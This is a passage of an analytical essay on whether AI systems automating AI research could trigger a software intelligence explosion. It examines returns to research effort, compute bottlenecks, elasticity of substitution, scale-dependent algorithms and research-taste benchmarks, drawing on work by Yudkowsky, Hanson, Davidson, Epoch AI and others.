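Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so the second halving may take far more work than the first. Growth speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the work needed for each new improvement.

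### Reactors and toolmakers

In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky introduced this problem with the example of the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if *k* stays above 1, it grows exponentially.

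Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the gradual breakdown of fission products. If the reactor had reached the same *k* without the late neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky wanted to know the equivalent of *k* for an AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He described a "fizzle", in which each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one. In a "combustion", AIs gradually take over the world's research and the economy grows faster, but each AI contributes only a tiny fraction of the progress. In an "explosion", one AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves everybody else behind.

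Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect an intelligence explosion. As far as he could tell, evolution had not needed exponentially more time for each increase in the intelligence of human ancestors. He also argued that people had never been able to use their discoveries to make their own brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

He attributed the combustion view to Robin Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed that the summary was fair. The two had argued about it on a blog in late 2008, and their posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and continue in secret until it can take over most industries. He pointed out that tools have always helped people improve other tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually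 end quickly. By his count, no more than three in history have substantially changed the world's rate of economic growth.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build ever better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools had never made his team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that building useful tools takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

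Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed partly because his team's inventions did too little to improve the team's own abilities. A better mouse doesn't make an engineer much smarter. Engelbart also couldn't copy his engineers. A company running hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI researcher would have its own large community of toolmakers, so Hanson's objection is weaker against a population than against a single machine. It still has some force because the copies lack variety.

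### When growth speeds up

Chan and colleagues analyze the loop with an equation that economists use to describe innovation, often called the Jones model after the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- *A* is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves.
- *E* is the amount of research labor.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work.
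- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If it is 0, the same amount of research always improves software by the same percentage. The higher it is, the faster that percentage shrinks as software gets better.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of software, which is E^λ ÷ A^β. More labor raises this rate, but it falls as software improves because the easy improvements have already been made. Solomonoff's 1985 model had a λ of 1 and a β of 0, so nothing in it slowed growth.

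While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Once AI does all of it, halving the computation per researcher doubles the number of researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting a constant times *A* for *E* gives

growth rate of software = c × A^(λ − β),

where *c* is another constant. This rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, or *r*, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

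It is less clear that *E* is proportional to *A* when an improvement makes AI smarter instead of cheaper. Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the possible outcomes with a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, it has found enough improvements to double efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AIs, which together write two papers a month. The pace of growth after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes. The table also shows how long it would take to complete ten doublings and reach 1,024 AIs.

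| Outcome | Papers for each doubling | Months for each doubling | Months to reach 1,024 AIs | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 ... | 2, 3, 4.5 ... | 227 | 0.63 |
| Progress stays steady | 2, 4, 8 ... | 2, 2, 2 ... | 20 | 1 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 ... | 2, 1.5, 1.1 ... | 7.5 | 1.7 |

Improvements get harder to find in every row. In the last row, progress still accelerates because the work needed for each doubling rises by only 50% while the workforce doubles. Each doubling takes so much less time than the one before that infinitely many would fit into eight months.

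An *r* below 1 doesn't stop growth straight away. In the top row, there are eight AIs after nine and a half months. Eth and Davidson give a more realistic example where *r* is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and each later one takes 35 percent longer than the last. Software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year. That could take a population of 200,000 to 6 million before growth became slow.

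An *r* of exactly 1 is unlikely to occur by chance. But Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep growth close to steady by restricting AI research when progress feels too fast and relaxing the rules when it feels too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

### Estimating r from the past

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over research. If software and research labor have both been growing at steady rates, the growth rate E^λ ÷ A^β must have stayed constant, which is possible only if

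r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research labor.

*r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year, *r* is 2.

Eth and Davidson's simplest estimate covers computer algorithms of all kinds. The median type of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by around 7 percent a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an *r* of about 4, though Eth and Davidson put very little trust in this figure.

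They give more weight to Epoch AI's estimates for particular fields. For computer vision (training computers to recognize images), the median estimate of *r* is 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best way to allocate resources), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

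Eth and Davidson then adjust these numbers by judgment. They think *r* might double if they count improvements made after a model's initial training, and double again if they count new abilities as well as greater efficiency. Their best guess is therefore roughly 1 to 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stops growing. Both ends of that lower range are a factor of two from 1, so it gives little reason to favor either acceleration or slowdown.

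The most careful recent estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and combined this with existing estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, not necessarily in that order. Both include values below 1, so the data in both fields are compatible with a slowdown.

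Papers are a poor measure of the research that goes into commercial AI, much of which companies never publish. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's own growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language model training about threefold. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight and staff one third, based on how much OpenAI spent on each. With growth rates expressed as natural logarithms,

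r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

The estimate of *r* based more directly on a leading AI company is 0.96, just below 1, while the estimate based on the number of papers is well above 1 for the same kind of model. The margin of error is too large for 0.96 to be evidence of a slowdown, but it does weaken the case for acceleration.

These estimates also have less independent support than their number suggests. Nearly all the ones for AI come from Epoch AI or use its data, and Davidson is one of Chan's coauthors.

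### Reasons the estimates could be wrong

Researchers made all of these software gains while computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have depended on the extra chips. If so, *r* would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. Davidson illustrates this with image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months when measuring progress toward a fixed level of ability. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, replacing 9 months with 16 would cut the *r* for computer vision from 1.4 to about 0.8.

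Ho and Whitfill's own correction is larger. If computing power is as important to research as its share of spending suggests, holding it fixed would cut every *r* to a third of its estimated value, and even the 1.9 for language models would fall to about 0.6. Whether the correction is right depends on how well more thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers to that question from two versions of the same analysis in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

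Other omissions make *r* look too low. Most estimates leave out gains made after a model's initial training, such as those from fine-tuning it for particular jobs or giving it better tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single techniques of this kind often improved performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Making researchers smarter may also help more than adding more of them. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

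Defining a field too narrowly also causes errors. Language models often use residual connections, a technique that makes very deep networks easier to train and owes a lot to computer vision research. A count of language papers misses that research. OpenAI likewise builds on ideas from universities, where researcher and chip numbers have probably grown more slowly than at AI companies. Including universities would lower the measured growth in research effort and so raise *r*.

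An even more basic problem is that the estimates measure how efficiently companies can train a model, but the number of AI workers depends on how efficiently they can run one. Nobody knows whether *r* is similar for both.

### Ten times as fast in 17 months

To estimate how fast the loop could speed up, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results across the three fields. This gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* was about 1.4. They started from the current pace, at which better software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months.

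Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes only 76 percent as long. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about eight and a half doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. The total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

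By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If all the gains went into running more AIs, nine doublings would also increase their number from 200,000 to about 100 million on the same chips.

The calculation soon becomes absurd. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, and the ones after it are shorter still. Adding up infinitely many doublings gives

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months,

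so the equation puts infinitely good software less than two months after progress reaches ten times its current speed. Something that the equation leaves out would have to intervene before then.

The 17-month figure also depends on the difference between λ and β. The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, and this difference determines how strongly. Halving λ to 0.70 and β to 0.505 leaves *r* unchanged, but progress would then take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. A smaller λ may well be more accurate. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 2.6, as if they never duplicated each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and say that the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately.

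The table repeats the calculation with λ set to 1 and the first doubling still taking 4.5 months. It shows how long the population would take to grow 512-fold with different values of *r* from Ho and Whitfill's results.

| r | Source of the value | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | Lowest end of any interval | 3.1 times | 4,700 years |
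| 0.73 | Low end of another interval | 1.3 times | 12 years |
| 1.0 | Threshold for acceleration | Same | 3.4 years |
| 1.4 | Average used by Chan and colleagues | 82 percent | 21 months |
| 1.9 | Highest central estimate | 72 percent | 15 months |
| 3.2 | Highest end of any interval | 62 percent | 12 months |

The exact value of *r* makes little difference above the threshold, because the first few doublings take up most of the time, but small differences matter much more below it. An error that lowers *r* from 1.4 to 0.7 changes the time from months to more than a decade.

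These calculations may understate the starting pace, since they begin at the speed of today's researchers. If millions of AI researchers joined them at once, the first doubling would probably be much quicker. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two.

### Why growth wouldn't become infinite

Economists designed the Jones model for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill warn that the model may fail badly when research effort grows by several orders of magnitude in a few years. With enough researchers, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes. It has nothing like Trammell's ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

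Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives another reason that the equation produces infinities. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as though every tiny advance immediately helped produce the next. But AI researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

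Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and improves at a rate of *A*² a year. If improvement is continuous, *A* becomes infinite after one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year, *A* reaches only 2 after the first year, then 6, 42 and 1,806 over the next three. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* never becomes infinite. Ord proves that if the time between improvements stays above some minimum, *A* can't become infinite by any particular date, however large each improvement is.

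If the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, even modest improvements can add up to infinity. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Timing also mattered in Fermi's reactor, where the output would have doubled more than a thousand times faster without late neutrons.

This result rules out infinite growth but not a very large explosion. In Ord's example, *A* grows almost two-thousandfold in four years. A company with 200,000 AI researchers would need only nine doublings to reach 100 million, which is well within what faster-than-exponential growth could deliver.

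Ord also objects to calling this an intelligence explosion. If *A* measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of AI researchers of the same ability, which he calls a labor explosion. The equation is therefore well suited to predicting the size of a population but less useful for predicting what that population could do. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Ord sees the equation as a rough lower limit, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter whenever that was more useful than making them more efficient.

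### Three years of progress in one year

Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden tried to include more of these uncertainties in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagined a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labor while its number of chips stays fixed. They ran many simulations of this scenario with different values for the most uncertain quantities.

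One of these is the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden assume that software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The median is far below 900 because the AIs would have to share the same chips for their experiments. There is little evidence for this range. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times.

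They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for the fixed number of chips and for AI becoming smarter. They cap efficiency at between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times the starting level, and reduce *r* toward zero as software approaches the cap. The simulations therefore can't produce infinite growth, and even an explosion eventually slows down.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and a 40 percent chance that it would happen within four months. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress at about 20 percent within one year and 10 percent within four months. A year of progress here means a year's gains at the recent pace, from better software and more computing power combined. They attribute half of those gains to software, so better software alone would have to deliver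 six years' worth of its usual gains to match three years of overall progress.

Roughly three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden equate three years of progress with a thousandfold increase in computing power for training, so six years would be equivalent to a millionfold increase. They cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that this might allow a thousand times as many AIs, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. On that estimate, a company that began with 30,000 expert-level AI researchers would then have 30 million without adding any chips.

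Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. Their estimate of the chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump, also about 60 percent, follows directly from the range they chose for *r*. If Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed computing power is right and *r* is below 1, progress would slow after the jump, though the jump could still be large.

Other forecasters disagree with Davidson and Houlden in both directions. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in AI 2027. They also cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would continue past a tenfold gain in efficiency. That gain would take 200,000 AI researchers to 2 million, about the population of a large city. Davidson and Houlden expect efficiency to grow by at least several orders of magnitude, but they think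 30 years of progress in one year would require either an extraordinary amount of room for improvement or a completely new approach to AI.

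## Would growth stall for lack of computing power to run experiments?

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new way of training a model will work until they train one with it, and that takes chips. If AI researchers multiply while the number of chips stays the same, more and more of them will be waiting for results. Davidson considers this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion.

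AI companies already use most of their research computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments.

A growing workforce would leave each researcher with a very small share of these machines. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had about 620,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 that weren't serving customers. That would give 3,000 researchers about 200 chips each, but 200,000 AI researchers only about three each. With seven million, about eleven would have to share each chip.

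The AI researchers could use the computers much more carefully than people do now. But eventually they would be making the best possible use of them, and each discovery would still take more experiments than the last, so progress would slow however many researchers there were.

### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a laboratory has ten chips, and every experiment takes one researcher and one chip for a week. If the laboratory grows from ten researchers to a hundred, it still runs ten experiments a week. Economists would call researchers and chips perfect complements in this case. If a week of thought could always replace a week of chip time, they would be perfect substitutes, and ninety more researchers would add as much to research as ninety more chips.

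Real research is somewhere in between. Economists often describe such cases with a production function, a formula that converts amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of research, *K* is computing power and *L* is research labor, with all three equal to 1 today. The coefficients of ½ give the two inputs equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ) and measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table keeps computing power at 1 and shows how many times faster research becomes as research labor grows.

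| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | None |

If computing power is fixed and σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power, is below 1, adding labor speeds up research only up to a limit. If σ is 1 or more, research keeps getting faster as labor grows. The value of σ changes research speed by less than a factor of two when the workforce grows tenfold, but by an enormous factor when it grows a millionfold.

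The top row is close to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. Epoch AI researchers have cited that estimate to argue that a software intelligence explosion could stall before efficiency rose tenfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times the present pace.

Whitfill and Wu work out what the elasticity, σ, means for an explosion when chips are fixed and AI can do all the research. If σ is above 1, computing power doesn't hold growth back in the long run, and growth accelerates whenever the returns to research effort, *r*, exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, extra labor counts only in proportion to its share of research spending. This correction cut Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* to a third.

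If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if discoveries get easier as software improves. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Opposite answers from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power substitutes easily for labor, companies should have responded by using a lot more of it per employee, and they did. For each 1 percent fall in the relative price, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6 percent, which makes σ about 2.58.

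The second version of the analysis assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The largest models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. Companies did not respond by hiring people instead of running experiments. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the margin of error easily includes zero, the value for perfect complements.

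The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they can stay the same size, an algorithm that halves the computing power needed for training lets the same chips run twice as many experiments. If they have to grow, the company uses the better algorithm to train a more capable model, the experiments get larger to match, and the same chips can run only as many as before.

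The data can't settle this. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing power. They assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year, based on a news report of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

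The fixed ratio is especially damaging to the second version, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. It also puts training computation on both sides of the equation, so some of the close fit is built in, even though the equation explains 98 percent of the variation. The ratio itself is doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in the same year.

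The first result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 would impose a high ceiling, around 270 times today's pace with equal weights. When they used only data from 2020 on, the two calculations gave 1.49 and −0.77, with wide margins of error.

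Whitfill and Wu are also among the authors of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive.

### Would the ceiling be low?

Davidson replies to the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough note. He first argues against using estimates from other industries. In the data behind them, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster.

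This is an equally good reason to distrust a ceiling of six and a forecast of no ceiling, because nobody has observed a research field in which labor grew a thousandfold while equipment stayed the same.

Estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher, close to 1. One explanation is that companies eventually reorganize production around whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks, where people would need years. They could draw up the plans that quickly, but finding out whether the new way of doing research worked might itself take experiments.

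Davidson also finds low limits on the pace of progress hard to believe, because unlimited talent could optimize every piece of code, design cleverer trials and stop the unpromising ones early. He thinks a maximum below 10 times the present pace is implausible, and he doubts one below 30. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. That suggests talent matters a lot, but none of them has seen such a situation. Davidson admits that a skeptic could simply accept a low limit.

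His most important reply is that researchers need experiments, not chips themselves, and an experiment can be made to use less computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. It can also run twice as many experiments, as long as it experiments on models of the same ability as before. Doubling both inputs doubles output in the production function, whatever the elasticity. Growth then depends on *r* again, and the ceiling disappears.

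A company that wanted a bigger workforce of the same quality could meet the condition about ability by training equally capable models at lower and lower cost. If it wanted each generation to be smarter than the last, its experiments might have to grow. A shortage of computing power is therefore a greater threat to growth in intelligence than to growth in numbers.

Davidson doubts that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Over the past ten years, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, which left enough for fewer and fewer experiments of that size. If such experiments had been essential, he argues, progress in algorithms would have slowed.

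He adds that there are many routes to better AI, and only one has to avoid the bottleneck. Better tools for existing models, for example, need no large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues show how gains from such a route could run out, using arithmetic like that of Amdahl's law. If AI researchers can't reduce half of the computing a system uses, they can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as with software for running models, and less with new model designs. Reducing the computing power needed to run models would directly increase the number of AI workers, but some of these improvements have low limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, improving that program can at most double its speed.

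Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. In that range, he expects the bottleneck to matter little until AI labor is around 100,000 times the human contribution. The table suggests that it could matter sooner. With a thousand times the labor, research is much faster at both ends of the range, but it is 32 times as fast if σ is 1 and only 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83.

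He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite the bottleneck. He defines such an explosion as software improvements alone producing, in less than a year, the same progress as a 100,000-fold increase in training computation. That is a very demanding definition, since at the tenfold-a-year rate he and Houlden use elsewhere, it amounts to five years of overall AI progress in one. Growth far below that threshold could still turn 200,000 AI workers into millions.

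### Learning from small experiments

If researchers can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth the size of their largest training run, they can run a thousand experiments with the computing power of that one run. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but computing power remains a bottleneck if that ratio is fixed, because the small experiments still have to grow in proportion to the largest models. To avoid the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones, which Davidson thinks they might do.

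At least two important improvements in AI would have looked less valuable in small experiments. Epoch AI researchers estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by training small models with and without the period's main innovations. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for the improvements they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

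Most of the missing progress seems to come from changes that help large models far more than small ones. The biggest was the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use. It replaced the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By extending their fitted curves, they estimate that the transformer's advantage is 77 times at the scale of 2017 models and about 350 times at the scale of 2023 models. On those curves, the advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation.

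The other change concerned how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more text. An influential rule from 2020 favored bigger models, but in 2022 a DeepMind team training a model called Chinchilla found that developers should increase both equally. The two rules give similar results at the scales the earlier team tested and diverge at larger ones. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original experiments, so extrapolating from small runs has misled the field before.

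Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. This weakens Davidson's argument based on the past ten years. Algorithms may have appeared to improve steadily because companies kept using the transformer at larger scales, where it had a greater advantage, rather than because researchers kept making discoveries without large experiments. It also weakens his point about experiments needing less computing power, since small experiments have gained much less from better algorithms than large ones.

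In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, James Tillman, a researcher there, uses figures from an earlier version of the same study to calculate that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months while computation was growing. If models had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled only about every 13 months, and even that slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer.

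In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (November 2026), Tillman and Davidson discussed the worry that AI researchers with little computing power could have an idea as important as the transformer and discard it because it looked unremarkable at the only scale they could test. If each of 200,000 researchers had three H100 chips running at 30 percent of their rated speed, one researcher's month-long experiment would use about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the computation Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

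They wouldn't have to divide the chips equally, however. Thousands of researchers could test ideas on small models and save most of the hardware for a few large trials of the best ones. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this could work quite well. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017. The results still showed the transformer's advantage growing with size. Researchers who test an idea at several small sizes can see how its performance changes with size, as well as how it does at each one.

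The trend gives only a rough idea of the size of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, but their estimate ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold when they changed the difference between the two designs' slopes by 25 percent in either direction. They also knew in advance which invention to test. AI researchers would have to pick it out of thousands of candidates, including some that might do worse than existing methods until the models were large.

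Tillman thinks scale dependence can also count in favor of an explosion. If new algorithms become useful at each larger scale, a company that had already built enormous data centers might find many that nobody could have noticed before. AIs that took over the research at that point could make rapid progress for a while even if the company added no more chips. Scale dependence also makes past progress a poorer guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower than the record suggests.

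### Choosing better experiments

Researchers can also save computing power by choosing their experiments well, a skill they call research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI models with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours.

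They also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and gave them the same budgets and AI coder. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the efficiency of the experts' best attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

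This kind of skill has the same effect as adding chips. It multiplies *K* instead of *L* in the production function, so it raises the maximum pace. If σ is 0.83 and AI researchers get 2.3 times as much from each hour of chip time, that maximum goes from 32 times today's pace to about 74. On these problems, a better researcher considerably increased the supply of experiments, which the objection assumes is fixed.

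Measured by final score, regardless of how much chip time the models used, performance relative to the experts doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The two results are compatible. If the last hours of a run improve the score only slightly, a model that would finish with a slightly higher score than the expert can match the expert's score with far less computing power.

The researchers also tested whether extra thinking can replace experiments, which is close to a direct measure of substitution. Claude Opus 5.0 did better when they let it reason for longer. In one version, it had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. It began predicting results and setting conditions for abandoning a trial. Its efficiency rose by 38 percent, while the total cost of a run rose by 53 percent. The confidence interval for efficiency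 runs from a 14 percent loss to more than a doubling, so there may be no effect, and the test covered only six of the problems.

A researcher who could predict every result would not need to run experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments from their descriptions and the scores of earlier trials. They compared the models' errors with those of a simple guess, that each score would match the previous one, and with the minimum error set by randomness in the results. The best models closed about half the gap between the two. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of it around October 2030. The experiments tested small changes to familiar kinds of training, though, and the results of a truly new method would probably be harder to predict.

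The test suited the models because each problem had a clear score, usually available in under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of experts who could see their scores. Models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

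The models also didn't invent anything. None of the 540 final submissions that the researchers classified contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts invented nothing new either, so this isn't evidence that people are better at it. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to make a major discovery, but the result leaves open whether AI could find an advance as important as the transformer with a limited supply of experiments.

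The problems were also fixed in advance, whereas researchers in a company have to decide what is worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by showing models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for the researchers' agreement with each other. An AI workforce with this weakness could waste computing power on well-designed experiments about unimportant questions.

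TasteVal therefore supports Davidson's claim that better choices can save computing power, but only for small experiments. Forty hours on one H100 provides little more than 10²⁰ FLOP even at full speed, and the winning methods weren't tested on larger models, where Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest the greatest difficulty lies.

If the measured trend held at larger scales, it would change forecasts substantially. Jaffe and Sherburn put it into a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. This raised, from 51 to 88 percent, the estimated chance that improving taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. They call their calculation a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in research on the largest models as it did on eight problems that each fit on a single chip.

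## Would data, training time or work that needs people hold it back?

AIs doing the research would still need data and time to train the next model, even if they had enough chips for their experiments. They would also need people for any work they couldn't do themselves.

### Learning without human examples

Language models learn mostly from human-written text, and people write too slowly to keep up with the growth of AI training. Experts can produce extra material, such as a step-by-step record of how to design an experiment. But Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a model that is already better than they are.

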